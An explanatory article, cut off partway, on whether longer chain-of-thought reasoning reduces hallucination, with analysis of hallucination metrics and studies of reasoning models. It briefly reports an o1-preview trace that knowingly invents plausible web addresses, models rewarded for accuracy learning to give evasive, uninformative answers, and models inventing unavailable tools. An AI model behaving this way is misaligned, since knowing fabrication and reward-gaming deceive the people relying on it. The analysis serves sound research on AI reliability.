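# Does longer chain-of-thought reasoning reduce hallucination through self-correction?

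## The claim and the argument for it

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact. On a short question, it is a wrong answer where the model could have written "I don't know". Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers and researchers have often suggested that this reduces hallucination because the extra steps give the model a chance to catch and correct its own mistakes. This argument depends on several assumptions, and an experiment that supports one of them may not support the others.

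### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a question $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, $p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

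A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes in ordinary language before its final answer. Any capable model will write one if the prompt asks for it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought by default, and that text is called the thinking trace. The length of the trace is separate from the length of the answer, so a model may write thousands of tokens of trace and then answer with a single year.

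*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) represents generation as two steps, in which the model first samples a trace $c$ from $p(\cdot \mid x)$ and then an answer $y$ from $p(\cdot \mid x, c)$. Reasoning therefore affects the answer only through $c$. The model cannot delete part of the trace, so if it writes a false date and then corrects it, both dates remain in the text on which the answer depends.

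Much of the research on hallucination uses closed-book questions, which are factual questions that the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. They suit tests of self-correction because any correction must come from the model itself.

### Where the claim came from

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way to solve reasoning problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, each with its intermediate steps, before a question. Large models imitated the format, and the largest ones more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Wei and colleagues suggested that the steps break a problem into parts and let the model spend more computation on harder problems. They also noted that a written chain gives human readers "opportunities to debug where the reasoning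 path went wrong", but they did not claim that the model corrects itself or hallucinates less.

Self-correction became part of the argument in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improved the model's chain of thought, and that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes." The announcement's evidence comes from mathematics, programming and science exams, and it does not mention hallucination.

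OpenAI published the hallucination figures the same day in the system card, a safety document (OpenAI, 2024). On SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions, an early version of the model, o1-preview, had a hallucination rate of 44%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a long trace. Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's research lead, told The Verge, "We have noticed that this model hallucinates less", and PC Gamer's *Look out, OpenAI's latest chatbot hallucinates less* repeated the remark.

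The claim joins OpenAI's statement about correcting mistakes to its statement about hallucinating less. OpenAI did not say in either document that the first explained the second, and the figures give some reason for caution. The share of right answers on SimpleQA rose only from 38% to 42%. If this share and the hallucination rate are both percentages of all questions, as their sums suggest, then about 13 of the 17 points by which wrong answers fell came from o1-preview leaving more questions unanswered. OpenAI also mentioned "anecdotal feedback that o1-preview and o1-mini tend to hallucinate more" than their predecessors, a sentence that OpenAI (2024) dropped from its December update of the card. The finished o1 also had a hallucination rate of 44%, but its share of right answers was 47%, so on the same assumption abstention would account for roughly half of the fall in wrong answers.

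The best-known example of the mechanism comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. The paper describes R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems with rewards only for a correct final answer and a prescribed format. Nobody taught the model to check its work, yet its traces grew longer and began to include verification and reflection. In one trace, the model interrupts its work on an equation with nested square roots: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek-AI presented this as a model learning to rethink, but it is a weak example of correction. The algebra printed before the interruption is right, the lines after it repeat the same opening steps, and the extract stops before any answer, so the reader does not see the model find or fix an error.

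OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's extract both concern problems with checkable solutions, but others have extended the idea to factual claims. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) cites earlier studies for the view that reasoning lets models "verify intermediate steps before committing to final answers". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls it intuitive that thinking should make a model more reliable, then cites studies that found otherwise. Early measurements were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, but OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 33% of an internal set of questions about people, compared with 16% for o1 (table reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) still associates reasoning with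 fewer hallucinations, stating that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning.

### The five premises

For longer reasoning to reduce hallucination through self-correction, all of the following must hold:

1. Some of the false statements in a thinking trace are ones that the model could recognise as false.
2. A longer trace contains more checks on earlier statements.
3. Those checks find the errors.
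4. The revisions that follow repair more answers than they spoil.
5. The fall in false final answers comes from these revisions and from nothing else.

Premise 1 is weaker for facts than for mathematics. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, admitted that he did not know the capital of Bhutan. He then offered Sudoku as a problem where longer thinking clearly helps, because "it's really easy to recognize when you have the correct solution". A person who has never learned the capital of Bhutan cannot check an answer this way. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* similarly argues that a model that lacks a fact also lacks the knowledge it would need to verify that fact. The premise therefore applies only to errors that conflict with something the model has stored.

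Such errors exist. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 o1-preview responses to synthetic prompts. In 0.38% of them, it flagged a hallucination and some evidence in the trace that the model knew the information was false. In one case, a user asked for more references on brownies. The trace includes a reminder that the model cannot retrieve real web addresses and so "should format plausible ones", and the answer lists pages that do not exist. This supports premise 1 but counts against the rest of the argument, because recognising the problem did not lead the model to correct it.

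A word count offers some evidence for premise 2. DeepSeek-AI tracked words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" during the training of R1-Zero and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of reconsideration. The count is a loose measure because the list also includes "but" and "however", which can appear in a trace that contains no checking. It also follows one model through training rather than comparing short and long traces from a finished model.

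A check can also miss the error or confirm it, and then premise 3 fails. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes traces in which reflection reinforces a false claim. Chain-of-Verification, an older technique, guards against this with a procedure in which the model drafts a response, plans questions that would test the draft, answers them independently and then revises. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists Chain-of-Verification among methods that reduce hallucination, but notes that researchers still dispute whether models can correct themselves without outside feedback. The claim about reasoning models is bolder because their checks arise in the same running text as the error, and no separate procedure keeps them independent.

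Premise 4 comes down to simple arithmetic. Leave abstentions aside and suppose that a model's first answer, somewhere in the trace, is wrong on a share $w$ of questions. Let $r$ be the share of those wrong answers that revision makes right, and $s$ the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong. The share of wrong answers then falls only if

$$w\,r > (1-w)\,s.$$

If 40% of first answers are wrong, and revision corrects 20% of wrong answers ($r = 0.2$) and spoils 10% of right ones ($s = 0.1$), it corrects 8 answers in a hundred and spoils 6. On an easier test, where 10% of first answers are wrong, the same rates correct 2 and spoil 9. Revision could therefore raise a model's accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, even if $r$ and $s$ stayed the same.

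Premise 5 is easy to overlook but necessary, because wrong answers could become rarer without self-correction. A longer trace might bring out a stored fact that a direct answer would have missed, or the additional tokens might provide more computation. The model might also decline to answer more often, or make several attempts within the trace and choose among them. Self-correction here means that the model replaces a false statement with a true one because it detected the error, and none of these cases involves that. If only premise 5 is false, revisions explain some of the improvement, but how much remains an open question.

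### A trace with a corrected date

Consider the closed-book question of when Charlotte Brontë published *Jane Eyre*, and an invented trace:

> Jane Eyre came out in 1857. Wait, Brontë died in 1855, and she was alive when the book appeared. So 1857 cannot be right. It was 1847.

The final date is correct, and the first is an understandable mistake, since another of her novels, *The Professor*, came out in 1857. The obvious interpretation is that the model wrote a false date, detected a conflict with the year of Brontë's death, and changed it.

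The clash rules out 1857, but it gives no reason to prefer 1847 to 1846 or 1850, so the right year has to come from memory. The model might have recalled it without the clash. A few more sentences about Brontë could have made 1847 the likelier continuation even if they contradicted nothing, and a remark about her childhood in Haworth might have helped as much as the year of her death. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) concludes that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored, so late recall is a serious alternative to self-correction as an explanation for any trace of this kind.

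Chance could produce the same words. Suppose that each time the model writes the date it draws 1847 with probability 0.6 and 1857 with probability 0.4, whatever it wrote before. Among traces that give the date twice, 24% go from wrong to right (0.4 × 0.6) and another 24% go from right to wrong. The model is right 60% of the time at the first mention and 60% at the second, so rethinking has gained nothing. Nearly a quarter of the traces would still look like successful corrections, and anyone who collected only those would have a persuasive file of examples. The bad switches can sound just as reasonable: "It was 1847. Wait, that was Wuthering Heights, so Jane Eyre must be 1857." (Both novels appeared in 1847.)

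A model's answers to the same problem vary considerably between samples. OpenAI reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics exam with one sample per problem, and 83% when the most common answer from 64 samples was used. The two figures would be equal if every sample gave the same answer.

Altering the trace might settle which account is right, whereas reading it more closely will not. One could change 1855 to 1865, remove everything after that sentence and let the model continue. The date 1857 would then contradict nothing, so if the model still arrived at 1847, something other than the contradiction must have led it there. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, applied a similar test to mathematics. They made small changes to the numbers in individual steps, and in the steps before them, and measured how far the model's confidence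 in its final answer shifted. For Kimi-K2.6, a large recent model, over 30% of the steps on one benchmark had almost no effect. Across the models they tested, such steps included some in which the model appeared to verify its own work.

### The version about consistency

Some accounts emphasize consistency between statements. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a long chain of thought partly by error correction, in which the model detects inconsistencies or mistakes and acts "to restore coherence and accuracy". A survey, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), holds that explicit intermediate steps make logical inconsistencies easier to identify. These accounts lead easily to a second version of the claim, that longer reasoning makes a model's statements more consistent with one another and that this consistency makes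 them truer. This version is attractive because it seems to require less of the model, which only has to notice that two statements cannot both be true.

A contradiction between two statements shows that at least one is false, but not which one. In the Brontë trace, the model could have kept 1857 and moved her death to 1865, or kept both dates and concluded that the book appeared after she died. Either repair would have produced a coherent story with the wrong year of publication. Resolving contradictions makes a trace more accurate only if the model tends to drop the false statement and keep the true one, which is premise 4 again. If a trace mentions only one date, it contains nothing that could contradict that date. Coherence may even mislead readers. Wang and colleagues point out that the structured, logical prose of reasoning models makes their false statements more credible and harder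 for users to detect.

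## How hallucination is counted, and why answer length matters

A model can make fewer false statements by correcting its errors, recalling more facts or producing fewer statements overall. A single hallucination figure rarely shows which of these happened, and researchers disagree on what the figure should count.

### Which errors the claim concerns

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that some studies check a model's output against facts about the world, while others check it against a supplied source or an instruction. For example, a user might supply an article that misdates *Jane Eyre* to 1848 and ask when, according to the article, the novel appeared. The answer 1847 is factually correct but contradicts the article, while 1848 matches the article but is factually wrong. Logical errors are a third kind. A model might write that Brontë was born in 1816 and published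 the novel in 1847, at the age of 29, which gets both years right but miscalculates her age, which was 31.

The claim about self-correction concerns statements that contradict facts about the world. Longer reasoning might well help a model subtract, or check an answer against a page it can reread, without improving its ability to recall a year from memory. Some benchmarks distinguish between these types of error. For example, *HalluScore* (2026) labels factual errors separately from unfaithful ones, and *HalluLens* (2025) classifies SimpleQA, which OpenAI used to compare o1-preview with GPT-4o, as a test of factuality.

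The separation is not perfect. One SimpleQA question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A wrong answer could come from a false birth year or from bad arithmetic, and the grade does not show which. But such questions are rare. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned version of the test, classifies 7.3% of its 1,000 questions as needing several steps and 3.7% as needing reasoning.

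### How SimpleQA grades an answer

SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions, each with one short reference answer that two people gave independently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is marked correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is marked incorrect, and so is a response that names both men, even if the tested model adds that it is unsure about van Dijk. Saying "I don't know" or advising the user to look the answer up counts as not attempted.

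The grader sees the final answer and the reference answer but not the thinking trace. A false date in the trace doesn't affect the grade if the model drops it before answering, as a test of self-correction requires. The grades seem dependable, because Wei and colleagues read 300 of them and disagreed with two. They estimated that about 3% of the questions have some fault, such as a second correct answer, so very small differences between models mean little. They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from older OpenAI models was wrong, so the scores describe performance on hard questions and are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use.

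SimpleQA Verified keeps the three grades but changes some of the rules. The original grader required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues gave most large numbers an acceptable range, so 8,333 became a correct answer to a question about United Nations volunteers, for which the reference is 8,282. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one counted as incorrect under the original instructions but counts as not attempted under the new ones. A model that ends its reasoning by listing the possibilities would therefore have a lower hallucination rate under the new rules.

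### The hallucination rate is a product

Suppose a model answers $c$ questions correctly and $i$ incorrectly, and leaves $n$ unanswered. Its hallucination rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Multiplying and dividing by the number of attempted questions, $c+i$, gives

$$\frac{i}{c+i+n} \;=\; \frac{c+i}{c+i+n} \times \frac{i}{c+i}.$$

The hallucination rate equals the answer rate multiplied by the error rate when answering. A model can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions or by getting fewer of its answers wrong.

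On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. When they answered, they were wrong almost equally often (46.2% and 45.9% of the time), but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 44% and Opus 4's was 16% because GPT-5 attempted more questions. Opus 4 also answered only 19% of all questions correctly, compared with 51% for GPT-5.

The answer rate and the error rate when answering can both fall without the model correcting any wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, then learns to decline 20 of the questions it used to get wrong. Its answer rate falls from 100% to 80%, its error rate when answering falls from 50% to 37.5%, and its hallucination rate falls from 50% to 30%. Its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is still 50%, which shows that the model gained no right answers.

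Abstention also accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in hallucination from GPT-4o to o1-preview, based on the three grades Wei and colleagues reported for each model.

### PersonQA, o1 and o3

A higher hallucination rate can likewise hide an increase in correct answers, as it did from o1 to o3 on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. OpenAI (2025) reported both accuracy and the hallucination rate in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The other rows of the table can be calculated from these two figures if both are shares of all questions.

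| PersonQA | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% |
| Answer rate | 63% | 92% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 36% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% |

OpenAI's wording casts some doubt on that assumption, because the card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". But if both figures covered only attempted questions, they would add up to 100%, and for o1 they add up to 63%. A later OpenAI document, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), defines the two measures as whether the model answered the question correctly and whether it answered incorrectly, which fits shares of all questions. The 42% accuracy that OpenAI first published for o1-preview on SimpleQA fits too, because Wei and colleagues found that the model correctly answered 42.7% of all questions and 47.0%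 of those it attempted.

Accuracy, hallucination rate and answer rate therefore all rose. OpenAI attributed this to o3's tendency to "make more claims overall", which produces more true claims and more false ones. On short questions, this means attempting more of them, and the table shows that o3 did. But the extra attempts explain only part of the rise in hallucination. If o3 had attempted 92% of the questions with o1's error rate per attempted question, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of all questions, and the actual figure was 33%.

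The additional questions may have been harder. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on every question that o1 attempted, the 29 points of extra attempts would consist of 12 points of correct answers and 17 of wrong ones, an error rate of 59%. That rate is plausible for questions that o1 had declined. But o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 had answered correctly. The totals are compatible with both explanations, and only a question-by-question comparison could decide between them. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

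The shift from o1 to o3 was smaller on SimpleQA. Accuracy rose from 47% to 49% and the hallucination rate from 44% to 51%, while the share of unanswered questions fell from 9% to zero. Neither test isolates the effect of longer thinking, because o1 and o3 are separately trained models.

The last row of the table uses the definition from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 specialist questions. It divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, which measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. By this definition o3's rate is 80%, although it answered only a third of all the questions wrongly. The difference matters whenever someone quotes a hallucination rate without its denominator. For example, *AA-Omniscience* reports a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% for GPT-5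 at its high reasoning setting, which means the model answered 49% of all questions wrongly.

Even with a fixed definition, the hallucination rate can change while accuracy stays the same. OpenAI's April 2025 card reported that o4-mini had 36% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate on PersonQA. In the gpt-oss card, published that August, o4-mini's accuracy was still 36%, but its hallucination rate had fallen to 36%. OpenAI did not explain the change. If it came from the model, o4-mini was leaving more questions unanswered. A different grader or prompt could also have lowered the rate.

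### Counting errors in long answers

These measures work because a short answer contains one claim that matters. The SimpleQA Verified grader ignores extra information that does not contradict the reference answer, so a paragraph with the right name and three false details counts as correct. A biography has no single reference answer, so the usual method is to split it into small claims and check each one.

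Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models to write about 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Brontë, born in Thornton, published *Jane Eyre* in 1847" would yield a birthplace and a publication date. The splitting is necessary because a sentence can be partly true, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences were. Other annotators then looked for support for each fact in Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of facts in an answer that the chosen source supports:

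$$P = \frac{S}{T},$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number. ChatGPT's biographies had an average precision of 58%.

An unsupported claim can still be true. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The name is correct, but it appears on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's, so an automated check against his page alone marks it as an error. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it does not mention. The unmentioned claims were the largest group for every model and dataset tested. A low precision score can therefore reflect incomplete evidence as well as an inaccurate model.

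The greater problem for comparing reasoning models is that precision does not penalise omission. An answer with nine true claims out of ten has a precision of 90%, while one with 34 out of 40 has a precision of 85%. The shorter answer has one error instead of six, but it leaves out 25 true statements that the longer one includes. Leaving out claims helps a model avoid errors in a long answer, as abstaining does on a short question, but omissions are harder to detect because nobody has a full list of what the answer should have contained. Min and colleagues warned that a model could raise its score by stating fewer facts. They also excluded responses in which the model declined to write a biography, as ChatGPT did for 14% of the names.

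Models trained to avoid errors do learn this shortcut. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for accuracy learned to give brief, uninformative answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe a stranger version. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited many correct facts about immigration law. The response was long, detailed and precise, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

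An early remedy came from the researchers who built LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers. Their score, F1@K, combines precision with a rough measure of completeness. As *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it out, an answer earns full marks for completeness once it contains $K$ supported claims:

$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}.$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. With $K=20$, the ten-claim answer above has a completeness of 0.45 and a score of 0.60, while the 40-claim answer scores 0.92. With $K=9$, the short answer scores 0.95 and ranks higher, so the ranking depends on the choice of $K$.

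*VERISCORE* sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so adding a model that makes many claims can change the other models' scores. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle and instead compare each answer with a list of facts drawn from retrieved documents. On 200 LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered 44% of the listed facts with a precision of 29%. GPT-4o-mini made about a third fewer claims but covered 43% of the facts, with a precision of 39%.

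Chen and colleagues avoid $K$ and report the number of supported claims alongside precision, which makes it possible to test OpenAI's remark on long answers. Across six benchmarks, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had lower precision than its non-reasoning counterpart Qwen 2.5 (38% against 51%) but made more supported claims per answer (27 against 22). It made more true claims and more false ones, as OpenAI described. DeepSeek-R1 does not fit this pattern, because it had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3 (45% against 55%) and also made fewer supported claims (27 against 31). R1 had beaten V3 on SimpleQA, so a gain on short questions does not guarantee one on long answers.

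### How response length affects precision

The length of an answer can change its precision even when the model stays the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. They asked for biographies of the 183 people used in *FActScore* and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts differed only in the length requested, from 100 to 500 words. They always took the model's most probable next token to remove sampling randomness. They checked each claim against Wikipedia and then, if it lacked support there, against Google results. This procedure agreed with human judges on 89% of claims, compared with 70% for the *FActScore* method.

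Precision in the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. In the descriptions it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, but fewer than five times as many true ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes in the biographies. One was that an early error leads to later ones, so they made the opening sentence false, for example by changing a date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell by only half a point, and precision over all the later sentences was slightly higher than without the false opening. A separate analysis found that an error made the next claim a little more likely to be wrong but had no reliable effect on the claims after it.

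Models might also become less accurate after writing a long text. To check this, the researchers requested a 200-word section on each person's career and varied the length of the section before it. When the preceding section covered early life and grew from 100 to about 400 words, the career section's precision fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the preceding section covered personal life, precision rose slightly.

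The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. The researchers compared 400-word texts about one part of a person's life with 400-word texts split equally between two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% in the single-topic texts and 88.3% in the split ones. Other pairs of topics showed similar gaps, up to 2.9 points. This is good evidence that depth on one topic matters more than length itself, but it is indirect because the experiment did not measure what GPT-4o knew. It also covers only one model, which is now old.

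This result makes self-correction harder to test. If a change to a model's reasoning also shortened its biographies, their precision could rise by up to four points even if the model corrected nothing. A change that made answers longer could lower precision and hide a real benefit.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) shows that adjusting for answer length can reverse a comparison. A model used the same documents to write concise, neutral or verbose answers to 50 questions. Concise answers scored higher than verbose ones on faithfulness to the documents, but after a statistical adjustment for length, verbose answers scored 0.110 higher. The study tested answers based on supplied documents, not facts from memory. Such an adjustment is also unreliable if concise and verbose answers seldom have similar lengths, so it is safer to control length when the model writes the answer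 than to correct for it afterwards.

### What an answer-length control must hold fixed

The control applies only to the answer, since the experiment is meant to vary the length of the trace. Both conditions need the same answer format, including the same permission to write "I don't know". Otherwise one condition may produce only a date while the other produces a paragraph with several claims that could be wrong.

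Answers with equal word counts can contain different numbers of claims, so the number of claims has to match as well. A sentence about someone's distinguished career contains little that could be wrong, whereas a list of dates and prizes of the same length could contain several errors. The claims must also cover the same subjects, or a model could reach the required number with off-topic claims, such as ones about immigration law. Word count still matters, because one of two answers with the same number of claims could be full of qualifications and explanations that a claim-splitter handles badly.

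Asking for the same length in both conditions does not ensure that the responses will be equally long. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gave several models a limit of 1,000 words, and their average response lengths ranged from 280 to 881 words. The study therefore grouped responses by actual length, but some models wrote nothing long enough for the upper groups. Grouping by length may also compare the two conditions on different questions, since a question that draws a long answer in one condition may draw a short one in the other.

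Answers can be matched for length by trimming the longer one. *Beyond Truncation* (2026), a study of methods for shortening answers, uses the opening of the original answer, cut to exactly the same length, as the baseline that any such method must beat. In a comparison of truthfulness, however, trimming introduces a bias. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so cutting the end removes a disproportionate share of the errors. Suppose the first ten claims in the 40-claim answer are all true and its six errors come later. Cutting it to ten claims raises its precision from 85% to 100%, which moves it ahead of the ten-claim answer at 90%. If longer thinking had produced the longer answer, the trimming would have created an apparent benefit of thinking.

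The opening of a long answer also differs from a short answer. In one pair of biographies from Zhao and colleagues, the 100-word version names the district where the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru was born, while the 200-word version gives only the region. Cutting the longer text in half would not recover the shorter one. It could also remove a later sentence that corrects an earlier mistake, which is the behaviour under study.

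A better control is to ask for the same facts in both conditions, such as a person's birthplace, first book and year of death. The model gives each fact on its own line and can leave any line blank. Without that option, it would be pushed to guess once it ran out of reliable facts. The researcher can count true claims, false claims and blanks separately. The simplest version of this design is a closed-book question with a one-line answer.

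## What happens to wrong answers when a model thinks longer

Several research groups have tested whether thinking reduces hallucination with closed-book questions that have one-line answers, which avoid most of the problems of answer length. Their results look contradictory. In one study, thinking halved the hallucination rate of one OpenAI model, while longer thinking raised the rate of another by 25 points. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

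Some studies compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly, as OpenAI did with o1-preview and GPT-4o. Two such models can differ in size, training data and readiness to answer, so thinking may not explain the gap between them. Other studies switch thinking on and off in a single model. A few leave thinking on and vary its length. Only these test whether longer reasoning reduces hallucination, because a model might gain a lot from its first few hundred tokens of thinking and nothing from the next few thousand.

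### Trace length and difficulty

Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning traces than right ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites two studies that found this. But it does not show that length causes errors, because models tend to write more when a question is hard. The survey also cites evidence that trace length often reflects how unfamiliar a problem is to the model from its training, and models are most likely to get unfamiliar facts wrong.

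Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions, it writes 80 short traces (10% end in a wrong answer) and 20 long ones (5% wrong). On the hard questions, it writes 20 short traces (60% wrong) and 80 long ones (50% wrong). Long traces are wrong less often on both sets of questions. Yet over all 200 questions, 41% of the long traces end in a wrong answer, compared with 20% of the short ones.

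The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote more as problems became harder, then wrote less on the hardest ones. If a model stops early on questions it cannot answer, its short traces will look worse than they should.

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the length themselves and asking the same questions at every length. There are three common ways to set the length. Many developers offer an effort level, a setting such as low, medium or high. Some offer a thinking budget, a number of tokens that guides how much the model thinks. The third method, budget forcing, works on models that researchers can run themselves. Whenever the model is about to end its trace, the software blocks the ending and appends a word such as "Wait", so the model has to continue.

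Each of these methods may change more than length. A model may be more willing to answer at high effort, and a small budget can cut off a trace partway through. Budget forcing inserts a word that the model did not choose and that hints at a mistake. If models could easily correct their own factual errors, that hint should help them.

### Reasoning models against other models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they came from, or with closely related ones. It used SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an older and easier set of trivia questions. The researchers left out the text excerpt that TriviaQA supplies with each question, so the models had to answer from memory.

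The reasoning models fall into three groups by training method. Models in the first group had fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. The second group had only reinforcement learning, and the third had only fine-tuning, usually on reasoning traces from a stronger model. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly before and after reasoning training, for two pairs of models from each group.

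| Training recipe | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
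| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B and its R1-distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that the shorter recipes increase it. Their figures support only a narrower conclusion about accuracy, because they do not separate wrong answers from missing ones. In one of their examples of hallucination, DeepMath-Zero is asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear. It repeats an invented line until it reaches its length limit and never gives a valid answer. Failures like this lower accuracy without adding a false final answer, and they may account for part of MiMo's 30-point fall on TriviaQA.

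Besides the recipe, the groups also differ in data and settings, because the models came from several developers. Yao and colleagues did not train any models themselves, and they call for experiments that hold the data and settings fixed.

Their study is more useful for what it found inside the traces. It describes two patterns in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same faulty thought in different words. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the trace reached. For instance, a distilled Qwen model had to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

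Flaw repetition can lengthen a trace by thousands of tokens without testing anything, which counts against the premise that a longer trace contains more checks. But it was not the usual reason for a wrong answer. Another language model identified flaw repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and a mismatch in 4.6%, so at least three-quarters showed neither. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

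In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained the models they compared. They studied how models use tools, which are outside programs a model can call, such as a clock or a weather service. Each question needed a particular tool, which the researchers withheld. For example, a user might ask for the current time in Park Forest Village when the model has no clock. The model should say that it has no clock, but it may invent one and report a made-up time.

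Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented tools on 34.8% of the questions. After reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks that required it to think before acting, the rate was 90.2%. When the researchers repeated the training with the same data, rewards and settings but without the thinking step, the rate reached only 41.4%. Training on maths problems without tools also made the model invent tools more often.

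The version without thinking is a valuable control, but the thinking model learned much more from its training. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45 with thinking and only to 0.28 without it. Part of what the thinking model learned may have been to use tools more readily. The test also has no questions that the model could answer correctly, so it measures only whether a model declines when it should. That matters for hallucination, but it does not show whether thinking helps a model replace a false fact with a true one.

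### One model with thinking on and off

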